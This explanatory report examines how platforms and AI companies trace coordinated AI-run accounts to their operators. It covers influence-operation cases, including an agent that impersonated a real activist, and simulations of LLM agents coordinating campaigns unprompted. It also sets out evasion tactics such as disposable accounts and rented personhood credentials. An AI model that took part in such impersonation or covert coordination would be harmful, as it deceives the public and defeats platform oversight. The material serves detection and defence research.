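In GTG-84006, many people shared one agent. Anthropic linked the network to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, and to its political front. The users worked through the agent platform Viktor, in which each workspace had its own long-term memory. Over time they saved rules in these memories, such as lists of banned words and approved sources, and one user added the movement's founding doctrine for others to reuse.

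The users didn't share account infrastructure or visibly coordinate, so clustering by address, payment and timing would probably have separated them. Anthropic connected them through the agent platform, the same playbook in every workspace, and the fact that at least four of them worked for the movement's official media.

If the movement assigned the users their work, it was the single operator behind the accounts. If sympathisers merely shared a tool and its instructions, they were coordinating without common control. Anthropic saw references to the movement's leadership and a committee approving material. It considers central direction likely but couldn't verify how much there was.

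A shared agent can make that question harder to answer, because it does some of what a manager would otherwise do. Anthropic observes that people who use such a central setup don't need to coordinate with or even know each other. Their output can still follow the same rules, since the agent reads them from its files.

The agent also impersonated a real activist. It read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then held live conversations with his contacts. Anyone comparing writing styles would have identified the activist as the author.

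Anthropic's labels don't settle how many operators there were, either. GTG-34001, for example, covers three Iranian accounts whose users worked for three different institutions.

### From ChatGPT to accounts on X

When a post on X contains text that ChatGPT has just written for a user, OpenAI can connect the ChatGPT account with the X account. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI used such matches to trace two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably from China. One group wrote comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills in the United States, and the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy.

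OpenAI then linked the tariff group's X accounts to others that had falsely claimed someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of these other accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company had to use the same sort of evidence as any outside researcher. Some of the accounts reposted a message that the tariff group had generated. On another occasion, accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours.

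To check whether this was a coincidence, OpenAI examined all the accounts that had quoted the post. All appeared fake, were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. This supports the link, but two customers who bought fake accounts from the same seller could produce the same pattern. OpenAI calls the two groups "likely" part of one network.

One of the tariff group's X accounts had also posted images of the Philippine president that an earlier Chinese operation had used. OpenAI didn't consider this enough to link the two, since anyone can copy an image.

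The evidence can be even weaker. In one case in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), OpenAI searched for online activity that matched tactics a user had described to ChatGPT. Such activity could belong to that user or to someone else using the same methods.

OpenAI's later reports cover other operators. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a group that promoted a self-described expert community based in Israel. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October) describes one Russian and one Iranian operation.

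The Russian operation in the October report involved people who apparently didn't know they were taking part. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a research centre in Latin America that the Russians seemed to control through an invented person. The centre recruited local staff, who carried out its research in good faith. Their accounts could pass any test of authenticity, and they would have given the wrong answer if asked who was in charge.

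In August 2026, X took down a reported 200,000 accounts. OpenAI's reports don't show that these belonged to any of the operations they describe. The accounts OpenAI had checked in the tariff case had apparently all been suspended by the time of its June report, so they can't explain the August takedown, though the same operator could have had others. OpenAI's 2026 reports also cover operators from China, Russia and Iran, so the takedown can't have been of one operation that matches them all.

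Showing that a takedown and a report concern the same operator requires matching the accounts or the infrastructure behind them, because a similar date or topic isn't enough. The figure of 200,000 also doesn't show how many operators ran those accounts.

### Error rates that nobody publishes

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how often it links an innocent account to a network, or how much of each network it misses. Their reports, like takedown lists, omit operators who left no usable evidence.

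Even a low rate of false merges would affect many people. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on an OpenAI statement about distillation, says that OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week. If it banned 20,000 in a week and 1% were wrongly linked, 200 innocent people would lose their accounts.

On 8 November 2026, many people reported losing their ChatGPT accounts without warning, including subscribers who paid $200 a month. 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) describes users who said they had followed the rules but lost their accounts over supposed links to banned ones. Accounts that shared a payment card or device were among the worst affected.

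These complaints are hard to assess. A reseller's customer has reason to claim to be an ordinary user, and OpenAI didn't explain the bans in its public reply. But a family that pays for several subscriptions with one card leaves much the same trace as a small reseller.

机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), also from China, describes an earlier ban that OpenAI reversed after 11 days with an apology. OpenAI had accused the user, a security researcher, of cyber abuse, so the case shows that its bans can be wrong but is not evidence of a clustering error. The same report describes a new limit, introduced around 2 November, on how many paid accounts can use one device or card. This limit makes bulk accounts more expensive, and OpenAI can enforce it without determining who operates them.

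Even a correctly identified network may contain innocent parties. Anthropic found that resellers often use access keys stolen from legitimate companies, so banning every account in the network would also cut off some of the victims. When Anthropic sees signs of resale, it can ask users for proof of identity and ban only those who fail the check. This gives wrongly linked customers a chance to keep their accounts if they are willing to identify themselves.

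Both companies also have a stake in what they report, because the laboratories they accuse of copying are competitors and they use these cases to argue for stricter export controls. This makes the missing evidence more important, though the accusations may still be true. Anthropic and OpenAI both accuse Moonshot, which lends the charge some support, but less than two fully independent findings would, because AI companies share information about such networks.

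Some of the influence cases have stronger corroboration from outside sources. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project, alerted Anthropic to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was involved. OpenAI reports that Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, independently found part of a Chinese network. That part was still running on X after OpenAI had banned the network's ChatGPT accounts.

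A company could measure its own errors by planting networks, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did on their simulated Telegram. It could give a separate team a few hundred accounts, route some of them through a service that also carries other customers' traffic, and assign them all the same task. Investigators who didn't know which accounts were planted would try to find them. The company could publish how many they found and how many unrelated accounts they included by mistake, without revealing which traces they used to identify the network.

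## Agents with a shared goal: a simulated campaign and a detector that starts from outcomes

Anthropic sometimes learned what an operator wanted by reading an instruction file. A social platform has no such file, but it can observe what a group of accounts achieves. If 200 agents have to raise a hotel's rating, most must give it a high score, however differently they write.

A shared purpose looks like better evidence than style or timing, because an operator can't remove this trace without giving up the campaign. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm partly as agents that pursue shared objectives while varying tone and content. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) cautions that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. The underlying idea is older than language models.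 *Distributional Footprints of Deceptive Product Reviews* (Feng, Xing and colleagues, 2012) argued that a business that hires people to write fake reviews inevitably distorts the distribution of its review scores.

### When a purpose leaves a trace

The argument assumes that the operator wants to change something the platform measures, and that doing so takes many actions in the same direction. It also assumes that the platform knows roughly what the result would otherwise have been, and that few genuine users are acting in that direction. Often at least one of these assumptions is false.

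Some operators have nothing to push. The laboratories that copied Claude wanted its answers, and collecting them moved no vote or rating.

A push can also be too weak to notice but strong enough to change the result. Suppose 10,000 people vote on a question that divides them evenly. By chance, the number of yes votes will typically differ from 5,000 by about 50. If an operator adds 100 fake yes votes, the yes count will on average be only 50 above half of the new total. That is within ordinary variation, but the fake votes will turn a defeat into a victory about one time in three.

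Changing people's opinions may take more agents. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a debate about abortion among 200 agents modelled on Reddit users. Adding five or 20 campaigning agents made no detectable difference, but adding 40 or more did. When 80 campaigning agents left after 30 of the 50 rounds, the shift they had caused persisted. If a platform notices such a shift late, the accounts behind it may no longer be active, although the platform's logs should still show which accounts took part.

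An operator can also spread its work over many targets. Selling one five-star review to each of 500 restaurants may be profitable, but it doesn't visibly change any restaurant's ratings.

The hardest condition to meet is that genuine users aren't pushing for the same outcome as the agents. If half a town wants a new bypass, fifty agents campaigning for it have the same goal as thousands of residents.

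### Ten agents and a hashtag

Agents with a common goal might also reveal themselves by helping each other. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated network resembling X. Ten campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election, and half of these agents sympathised with the campaign. All 50 agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B.

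The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also met in a private channel every five rounds, where each agent proposed three strategies and a separate "orchestrator" agent ranked the five best for everyone to follow. Each condition had three runs of 50 rounds.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint deliberation | Ordinary agents |
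|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible links within the campaign group that existed | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Share of those links that went both ways | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 | – |
| Share of campaign agents' reposts that came from their own group | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
| Similarity of posts in meaning | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Overlap in what two agents reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

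A link here means one agent commented on or reposted another's post. Links became denser once the agents knew their teammates, and deliberation added little. Nobody scripted who should repost whom, and the main text says the agents received no explicit coordination guidelines. However, the appendix says the prompt naming the teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination", so the rise from 0.74 to 0.89 could come partly from those instructions.

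The goal-only condition is more striking because those agents didn't know who their teammates were. Teammates made up only nine of the 49 other accounts (18%) but supplied 82% of what each campaign agent reposted. The hashtag probably helped them recognize each other, since at first only campaign agents used it.

The simulation shows that agents can build a dense network from a shared goal alone, but it used only one model, so it can't show how often they would. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested whether agents would save a useful intermediate result where a partner could find it. Nobody had told them that the partner existed, and their instructions said the storage was for their own convenience. Agents on Gemini 3.7 Flash never saved the result in 100 runs, those on Claude Sonnet 5 did in 9 of 50, and those on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano always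 did. A campaign run on another model might therefore leave a much sparser network than the simulated one.

Dense links also don't establish that agents share an operator. The researchers operated the agents in all three conditions, but the density of links changed with what the agents knew about each other. If ten strangers had each given one agent the goal-only prompt, the simulation would have produced the same data.

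### Measuring the outcome before looking at accounts

Guo and colleagues start from what the accounts changed. Their method divides activity into intervals, such as blocks of 30 consecutive ratings of one product. For each block, a program receives the number of ratings at each star level and the product's usual distribution, but no account names. It calculates

d = W₁(observed, usual) − the average W₁ that chance alone would produce.

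W₁, the Wasserstein-1 distance, is the smallest average number of stars the ratings would have to move to match the usual distribution. The subtraction makes honest blocks average zero if the usual distribution is right. Without it, evidence would slowly build up against every active account, because even honest ratings never match that distribution exactly.

The method looks up who took part only after it has fixed d for every block. An account's score is the sum of d over all its ratings.

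Suppose 10% of a kettle's buyers usually give it one star, 10% give two, 20% give three, 30% give four and 30% give five. In a block of 30 ratings, 20 come from genuine buyers who follow this pattern and 10 come from an operator's accounts, which all give five stars.

| Stars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pattern | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Block with ten fake ratings | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 16 |

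Turning one row into the other means moving ratings by 14 stars in total, so W₁ is 14/30, or 0.47. Subtracting the 0.24 expected on average from chance alone gives d = 0.23. If the operator does the same to seven other products with the same usual pattern, the expected scores are as follows.

| Account | Distorted blocks | Honest blocks | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's account, reused for every product | 8 | 0 | 1.84 |
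| Genuine buyer of eight products | 1 | 7 | 0.23 |
| Operator's account, used once | 1 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Genuine buyer of one kettle | 1 | 0 | 0.23 |

The reused account stands out because it keeps appearing where ratings are distorted, but the single-use account gets the same score as the 20 genuine buyers in its block.

### What the guarantees require

Guo and colleagues compare an account that acts only during a campaign with a normal account that is equally active on average but acts whether or not a campaign is running. If each account's own effect on the ratings is negligible, the gap between their scores grows on average by q(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀) per interval. Here q is the chance that an account acts in a given interval, p is the share of intervals with a campaign, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average values of d with and without one.

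The factor 1 − p means that a campaign that never stops can't be traced to its accounts, because all other accounts accumulate the same evidence. Simulations with 20,000 normal and 2,000 campaign accounts confirmed this. With about the same total number of campaign actions, the ROC-AUC was 1.0 when the campaign ran in 20% of intervals, 0.93 at 80% and 0.51 at 100%. The outcome was still measurably distorted at 100%.

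Another guarantee bounds the chance that a campaign account fails to lead an innocent one after T intervals. This chance is at most exp(−TΔ²/2c²) if the gap between them grows by at least Δ per interval on average, whatever has happened before, and no single change differs from its expected value by more than c. With Δ = 0.05 and c = 0.5, about 920 intervals bring the bound down to 1%. That 1% applies to each pair of accounts, so on a platform with 100,000 accounts it would still allow about 1,000 innocent ones to outrank a typical campaign account.

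### Planted ratings on Amazon

Guo and colleagues also tested the method on real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They used each product's first 120 reviews as its usual distribution. In a later block of 30 reviews, they changed six lower ratings to five stars and assigned those reviews to invented accounts.

The ROC-AUC was 0.50 when each invented account appeared once and 0.80 when each appeared 16 times. Much of that could reflect activity alone, because counting each account's reviews separated the groups almost perfectly once each invented account appeared at least twice. In a stricter test, every invented account had a counterpart with the same history in an unmanipulated copy of the data. When each appeared eight times, the ROC-AUC was 0.74, while counting reviews could do no better than guessing.

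The method can also detect changes that leave the average rating the same. It reached an ROC-AUC of 0.91 when the researchers made ratings more extreme in both directions.

In a separate test of weaker manipulation, most campaign accounts ranked below their twins. The products had enough lower ratings to change nine per block, but the campaign changed only three. The evidence was negative on average, and the ROC-AUC was 0.18. If a product's recent ratings have slipped, a few fake five-star ratings bring them back towards the usual pattern. The detector may therefore miss an operator who hides a product's decline, even though hiding a decline is among the most useful services a seller could buy.

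Ratings also drift on their own. In later reviews that the researchers left untouched, d averaged 0.104 per block, more than the 0.076 that six planted ratings added in the main test. At that rate, a genuine customer who reviewed eight products would get a score of about 0.8 from drift alone.

These problems matter when an investigator has to find the accounts. Guo and colleagues hid planted accounts with eight reviews each among about 1.68 million real ones. With accounts ranked by score, an investigator would have to check the top 5,144 to find half of the planted ones. Ranking by number of reviews would take only 907 checks, because few real accounts in the sample had as many as eight. The score was more useful among equally active accounts. The typical planted account scored higher than about 93% of real accounts with eight reviews.

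A high score means that an account was repeatedly present where outcomes were distorted. Guo and colleagues say that this doesn't prove coordination or intent. The score doesn't group accounts either, since two high scorers may never have rated the same product. To look for groups, the researchers added a measure of how often accounts reviewed the same products. On a mixture of rating manipulation and fixed teams of reviewers, this gave a ROC-AUC of 0.87, up from 0.75 for the better single measure. But a club whose members test the same gadgets would also look like a fixed team.

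### Agents that act once and disappear

The kettle seller's operator can keep evidence from accumulating by using 80 accounts once each instead of ten accounts eight times. Guo and colleagues exclude such disposable accounts from their method's scope. The platform can still detect that the ratings are distorted, and could discount them, but it can't tell which accounts are responsible. Measures like those in the hashtag simulation would fail too, because an agent that acts once has no time to build a network.

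Banning every single-use account would be a poor solution. Feng and colleagues found that about a quarter of named reviewers on TripAdvisor had written only one review.

Ignoring such accounts can hide an entire operation. The thousands of agents that exchanged answers on the German-language wiki used more than 3,700 names. Murtuza at first excluded agents with very few edits, which dropped some pages from the analysis because only short-lived agents had edited them.

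A platform can learn more by examining all the accounts behind a rating together. *Strength in Numbers*, by Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues, describes Stamper, a system that compares the reputations and join dates of these accounts with those of accounts behind ratings known to be honest. An operator can buy friends for a new account but can't change the join date the platform recorded. If most of a restaurant's reviewers joined in the same month, something is probably wrong, even if no individual reviewer looks suspicious.

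The test of Stamper's reputation part used businesses with more than 100 Yelp reviews. Stamper flagged 72 of the 74 businesses for which Yelp's own filter had rejected over half the reviews. It also flagged three of the 54 businesses with no rejected reviews, and only 3% of those with up to a tenth of their reviews rejected. So it detects heavy manipulation well but misses most light manipulation.

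Stamper makes disposable accounts more expensive because they need a history. In 2015, underground markets sold new Facebook accounts for $0.51 and four-year-old ones for $15, so 80 accounts would have cost about $41 new or $1,200 at four years old. This helps less on a platform for agents, where honest accounts may also lack a history. Every account was new when Moltbook opened, and an honest owner may create an agent for a single job.

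### A real crowd with a real grievance

When a restaurant appears in the news, people who have never eaten there often post reviews. Yelp (2026) reports that it placed 58% more alerts about unusual activity or public attention on business pages in 2025 than in 2024. It removed more than 80,000 reviews in connection with these alerts. Viral social media posts caused three quarters of the incidents.

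Guo and colleagues' method would correctly identify such ratings as distorted. But some people join one online protest after another. If a diner gives one star to four restaurants in four political controversies, the evidence against their account grows each time, just as it does for an account an operator reuses. Reuse therefore can't distinguish committed activists from Sybil accounts.

Links between accounts don't solve the problem either, because real activists also repost each other. In the hashtag simulation, over 80% of the sympathetic ordinary agents had adopted the campaign's hashtag by the time they had seen ten campaign posts containing it, so the campaign and most of its sympathetic audience were promoting the same hashtag. Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to train agents to imitate the statistical patterns of genuine protest.

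Yelp can deal with these cases without finding an operator. It can temporarily stop new posts on the page and remind users that reviews must describe first-hand experience, a rule that fake accounts and angry strangers both break.

### Independent agents that make the same choice

Suppose ten of the 30 kettle ratings come from shopping agents that each have a different owner but run on the same model, which tends to give five stars to anything that arrives on time. The block has the same ratings as the one with the operator's accounts, so d is again 0.23. If this happens with every product these agents rate, an agent that rates eight products will score 1.84, the same as the operator's reused account.

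In the hashtag simulation, the ordinary agents ran on the same model as the campaign agents but wrote posts that were much less alike and reposted fewer of the same items. This is limited reassurance, because the ordinary agents had different profiles and held opposing political views, whereas shopping agents may have nearly identical instructions. The simulation had no comparison group of unconnected agents that happened to have the same goal, so it can't show whether its measures would distinguish such agents from a campaign.

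A platform could instead compare each agent with others on the same model. If agents on that model usually give five stars for prompt delivery, ten more such ratings are no longer surprising. But the platform would need to know which model each agent runs on, and an operator could hide by choosing a model that already favours the operator's product.

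## Credentials that tie agents to a person

A platform can require each agent to prove its link to a person or an organisation before it may post, vote or claim a discount, instead of inferring who runs it. This requires the trusted authority that Douceur found indispensable, so the proof is only as reliable as the authority's checks.

### What a name or a signature proves

The simplest credential is a name that the agent gives for itself. Programs that visit websites usually send one with each request, but anyone can copy it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* that a marketplace received 414,210 visits in one week of October under the name of a popular consumer AI agent. All of them were failed sign-in attempts by attackers testing stolen passwords. The security firm Cequence counted about two thirds as many genuine agent visits that week across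 five industries. Grouping visitors by name would have put the attackers in the same cluster as the agent's real customers.

Real agents can also hide. In September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, a telephone company began receiving automated visits that looked like they came from ordinary desktop browsers. Within three weeks, the visits generated between 19,000 and 32,000 requests a day. The visitors signed in, read bills and put phones in shopping carts. They became distinguishable from customers when a new browser version came out. Customers took about two weeks to adopt it, while its share of the automated traffic rose from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours. This suggests that a single party maintained the browsers in the cloud, but that party is probably the agent's supplier and not an operator.

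Digital signatures prevent the copying. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, the company behind an agent publishes a public key and signs the agent's requests with the matching private key. The marketplace's attackers could copy the agent's name but not its signature. Signatures would have helped the telephone company less, because an agent that poses as a browser doesn't sign its requests.

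In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) go further and propose giving each running copy of an AI system its own identifier, which others could use to look up facts such as past incidents. Reid and colleagues list identity standards for agents among the missing pieces that other safeguards depend on.

Neither signatures nor identifiers show how many agents one party runs. Suppose ten agents of the same brand visit a site.

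| What the site checks | All ten belong to one person | Each belongs to a different person |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the request | One name | One name |
| Company's signature | One company | One company |
| Agent identifier | Ten identifiers | Ten identifiers |
| Personhood code | One code | Ten codes |

Only the last row differs between the two cases. A draft submitted to the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, describes a related problem. Records of who delegated what to an agent start from a key, an account or a running program, and they have no standard element showing that a verified person is behind them. The draft's proposal would let investigators trace any recorded action to an identified person, whereas personhood credentials reveal much less about their holders.

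### One secret, a different code on every site

A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real person who has only one such credential from the issuer, without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out the requirements and sketches how to meet them.

First, an issuer, such as a government or a company, checks that the applicant is a person and hasn't enrolled before. It can rely on identity documents, body measurements such as iris scans, or vouching by people it already trusts. Vouching is the weakest evidence of uniqueness, because someone with several separate circles of friends may be able to enrol once through each.

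The applicant's phone then creates a secret key and a matching public key, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of valid keys. The issuer can record that it has already used a passport number without recording which key belongs to the passport's holder.

When a site requires proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is "I hold the secret key that matches one of the public keys on this list." If the list has a million keys, the proof shows only that the visitor is one of a million people.

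The phone also calculates a code from the secret key and the site's name. The proof covers this calculation, so the holder can't make up a code. The code is always the same on one site and different on every other site, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from it to the key.

One way to get such a code is to turn the site's name into a number b, raise b to the power of the secret s, and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. In this toy version, the prime is 23, and b is 5 for the marketplace and 7 for the forum.

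| | Code on the marketplace | Code on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Mira's ten agents (secret 6) | 5⁶ leaves 8 | 7⁶ leaves 4 |
| Tom's one agent (secret 9) | 5⁹ leaves 11 | 7⁹ leaves 15 |

All ten of Mira's agents present the code 8 on the marketplace, whatever models, personas or schedules they use. If they all make insultingly low offers for the same bicycle, so that its owner loses faith in the asking price, the marketplace can show the owner that the offers come from one party. It can also limit each code to three agents, or suspend code 8 and with it all ten. But even if the marketplace and the forum compare their records, they can't tell that 8 and 4 are the same person. (With numbers this small they could try every possible secret, so real systems use vastly larger ones.)

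A site can also cap accounts without grouping them. If the calculation includes a counter that runs from 1 to 3, each person gets three codes that the site can't link to each other. This lets someone discuss a hobby and an illness on the same forum under separate accounts, but it also means the site can't use the codes to tell which accounts belong to the same person.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one becomes too powerful. A person could then hold one credential from each. On a site that accepts three issuers, 300 codes come from at least 100 people, provided everyone uses only their own credentials.

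### AgentKit and the 500 hats

World, formerly Worldcoin, is an identity company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. It verifies people with the Orb, a device that scans their irises. In March 2026 it released a test version of AgentKit, which lets people extend this verification to their AI agents. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes how AgentKit works alongside x402, a protocol agents use to make payments.

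According to Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity*, someone who has visited an Orb registers the agent's payment wallet in AgentBook, a registry on World's blockchain. When the agent visits a site, it signs a message to prove that it controls the wallet, and the site looks up the wallet in AgentBook.

Exa, which sells web search to agents, describes in *What is AgentKit?* how it limits free use by person. AgentBook gives Exa an anonymous number for the person behind each wallet, and all of that person's agents share the number. Each person gets 100 free searches and 100 free page retrievals a month, however many agents they register.

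World also gave away 500 hats, one per verified person. According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*, agents found the shop, applied the discount and placed the orders, and running more agents didn't entitle anyone to more hats. The giveaway shows that the cap works technically, but not that 500 different people wanted a hat, because one person could have borrowed a few friends' World IDs.

AgentKit seems to protect privacy less than the design that Adler and colleagues describe. Exa's lookup takes only the wallet address, so two sites that check the same agent should get the same number and could compare their records. If anyone can read the register, as is usual on a public blockchain, outsiders could also list every agent registered to each anonymous person. That would help researchers count operators, but it would be unwelcome to an owner who wants to keep two agents separate.

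In April 2026, World announced new or expanded partnerships with Zoom, Tinder, Shopify and other companies, but Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that it had struggled to persuade everyday internet users to join. World later opened AgentKit to individuals who use common agents such as Claude Code and OpenClaw. By October, people in more than 150 countries could download its identity app, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* notes that users still had to visit an Orb to prove they were human.

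### When renting a credential pays

A code identifies the holder of a credential, who may have rented it to somebody else. If an operator pays p for each extra credential and gains v from each extra identity, the operator makes k(v − p) from k extra identities, so adding identities is profitable whenever v exceeds p.

If renting a credential costs $20, an operator who rents 30 to claim 30 extra $100 hats comes out $2,400 ahead, assuming the hats resell at full price. If a request normally costs one cent, Exa's 200 free requests are worth only $2 a month, and nobody would pay $20 for that. A site can therefore protect itself by keeping the benefit per person small, but it can't always do so. A vote in a close election for the board of an online community may be worth far more than $20, and the site can't make it worth less without making it worth less to honest voters too.

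The gain from a rented credential also adds up across sites. If an extra identity earns $3 on each of ten sites, no single site would justify paying $20 for it, but together they bring in $30. This is hard to notice because the credential gives each site a different code, so sites can't link their accounts to the same credential. A suspension on one site therefore leaves the credential usable on the other nine.

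Adler and colleagues reply that limits make credentials scarce, so people who have only one will hesitate to part with it and the price should rise. That is convincing if the holder has to hand over the whole credential, but less so if he can lend it for a single site. Someone who never uses a particular review site loses nothing by letting a stranger register there in his name, and the sites he does use can't detect the loan because each one receives a different code. Adler and colleagues also warn of "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand the account to an AI. Workers already solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, for a fraction of a cent each.

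Frequent checks deter fake identities more than a single check does. Suppose a fake identity earns its operator $15 a month. If the operator pays a credential holder $20 once, the identity is profitable from the second month on. If the credential expires every month and the holder charges another $20 to renew it, the operator loses $5 a month. Honest users have to renew just as often, though, and some will give up.

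Rented credentials can also mislead an investigator, because 80 of them look like 80 independent people, much as 80 X handles did on Moltbook. A platform that trusts the credentials may stop checking payments, timing or text, but it should continue. Credentials can also cause false merges. If a woman registers agents for herself and her elderly parents, the agents would appear to have one operator even though they express three people's opinions.

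### Trusting the issuer, and getting past it

An issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist and sell them or use them itself. The privacy protections make this harder to detect, because nobody can see which credential an account used. Adler and colleagues suggest outside audits, and sites can stop accepting an issuer they distrust. Counting valid keys would reveal some fraud, for example if an issuer that served only residents of a town of 50,000 had 80,000 keys, but it would not reveal a few hundred invented residents.

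Some people can't get a credential at all. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees often lose theirs. Iris scans don't require documents, but they require a scanner within reach, and a hostile government could keep scanners out to silence its critics. Adler and colleagues answer that several kinds of issuer would together reach more people, and that sites can keep basic services open to everyone and reserve extras for verified users. Open access works well for free searches but badly for voting, where letting in people without credentials also lets fake voters back in.

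The codes reveal very little compared with uploading a passport, and a dissident could post under one without giving a name to the site or the issuer. But ordinary browser tracking continues, and a dishonest site can ask for a passport photo by pretending that the credential needs renewal. Fear of being traced may also be enough to make people speak less freely. And a single code links everything a person's agents do on one site, so an owner whose agents sell furniture and ask about debt relief on the same forum has to trust the forum with that connection.

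### Companies with many agents, and sites open to everyone

A hotel chain may have good reason to run 200 booking agents, one for each hotel. Under a limit of three agents per person, it would have to borrow the credentials of 67 employees, and this borrowing would look the same as the credential rental market that the limit is meant to stop.

A better solution is a separate credential for organisations, based on a company register, with a higher limit. The site would group all 200 agents under the chain's name, and an honest chain would rarely mind. Signed traffic suits this case because the chain could sign its agents' requests with its own key. But one party can own many companies. MiniMax, for instance, hid its reseller behind a shell company. An issuer would have to find out who ultimately owns each company, which takes more work than checking one passport.

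Many site owners also want to stay open to agents without a credential. Exa lets these agents pay for each request. Browserbase rents browsers to agents: those that pay but have no credential get a standard browser, while those with a credential get a better one that bot filters recognise. An operator who values secrecy can skip registration and pay. On these sites the credential limits who gets the extras, and unregistered agents remain as hard to group by operator as before.

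Adler and colleagues expect even a voluntary system to become informative. If owners with nothing to hide get their agents verified, people will grow suspicious of unverified agents, and more owners will join to avoid that suspicion. This argument depends on verification being easy. As long as it requires a trip to an Orb, most unverified agents will probably belong to people who haven't bothered, and distrusting them all would mostly penalize owners who have done nothing wrong.

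### Rules that make extra identities useless

A site doesn't need to know who runs which agents if running more of them brings no advantage. Economists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under several names. A flat price per request has this property because an operator pays the same for each request whether it runs one agent or 1,000, but a free trial for each new account does not.

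Auctions are harder. *The Effect of False-Name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) studies the problem in auctions where people can bid on combinations of items. A standard design allocates the items to maximize their total value to the bidders, and charges each winner for the loss their presence causes the other bidders. If each person bids under only one name, honest bidding is the best strategy.

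Suppose the auction is for two theatre tickets. Nora bids $10 for the pair and has no use for a single ticket. An operator also wants the pair but values it at $8. If both bid honestly, Nora wins and pays $8.

The operator instead sends two agents, each of which bids $9 for one ticket. Their bids total $18, so they win. Without the first agent, Nora would have won with her $10 bid. With it, the other bidders get $9 of value, all through the second agent. The first agent therefore pays the $1 difference, and so does the second. The operator gets both tickets for $2, a profit of $6, and the seller earns $6 less than in the honest auction.

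The seller can prevent this by selling the tickets only as a pair, with the highest bidder paying the second-highest bid. An operator then gains nothing from extra agents, because their bids can only raise the price. Nora wins and pays $8 again.

The drawback appears when two strangers each want one ticket and would pay $9 for it. Together they value the tickets at $18, but Nora still gets the pair because neither stranger alone bids more than $10. The seller can't make an exception for them, because their bids are identical to those of the operator's two agents. Yokoo and colleagues proved that if nobody can lose money by taking part honestly, no false-name-proof auction can always give the items to the people who value them most.

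In voting, the sacrifice is much greater. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2008) showed that voting rules under which extra identities bring no benefit can hardly respond to the votes at all. With two options, one such rule adopts an option if every voter supports it and otherwise flips a coin. An operator gains nothing from extra agents under this rule, but if 999 people vote to keep a moderator and one votes to remove her, a coin toss decides whether she stays.
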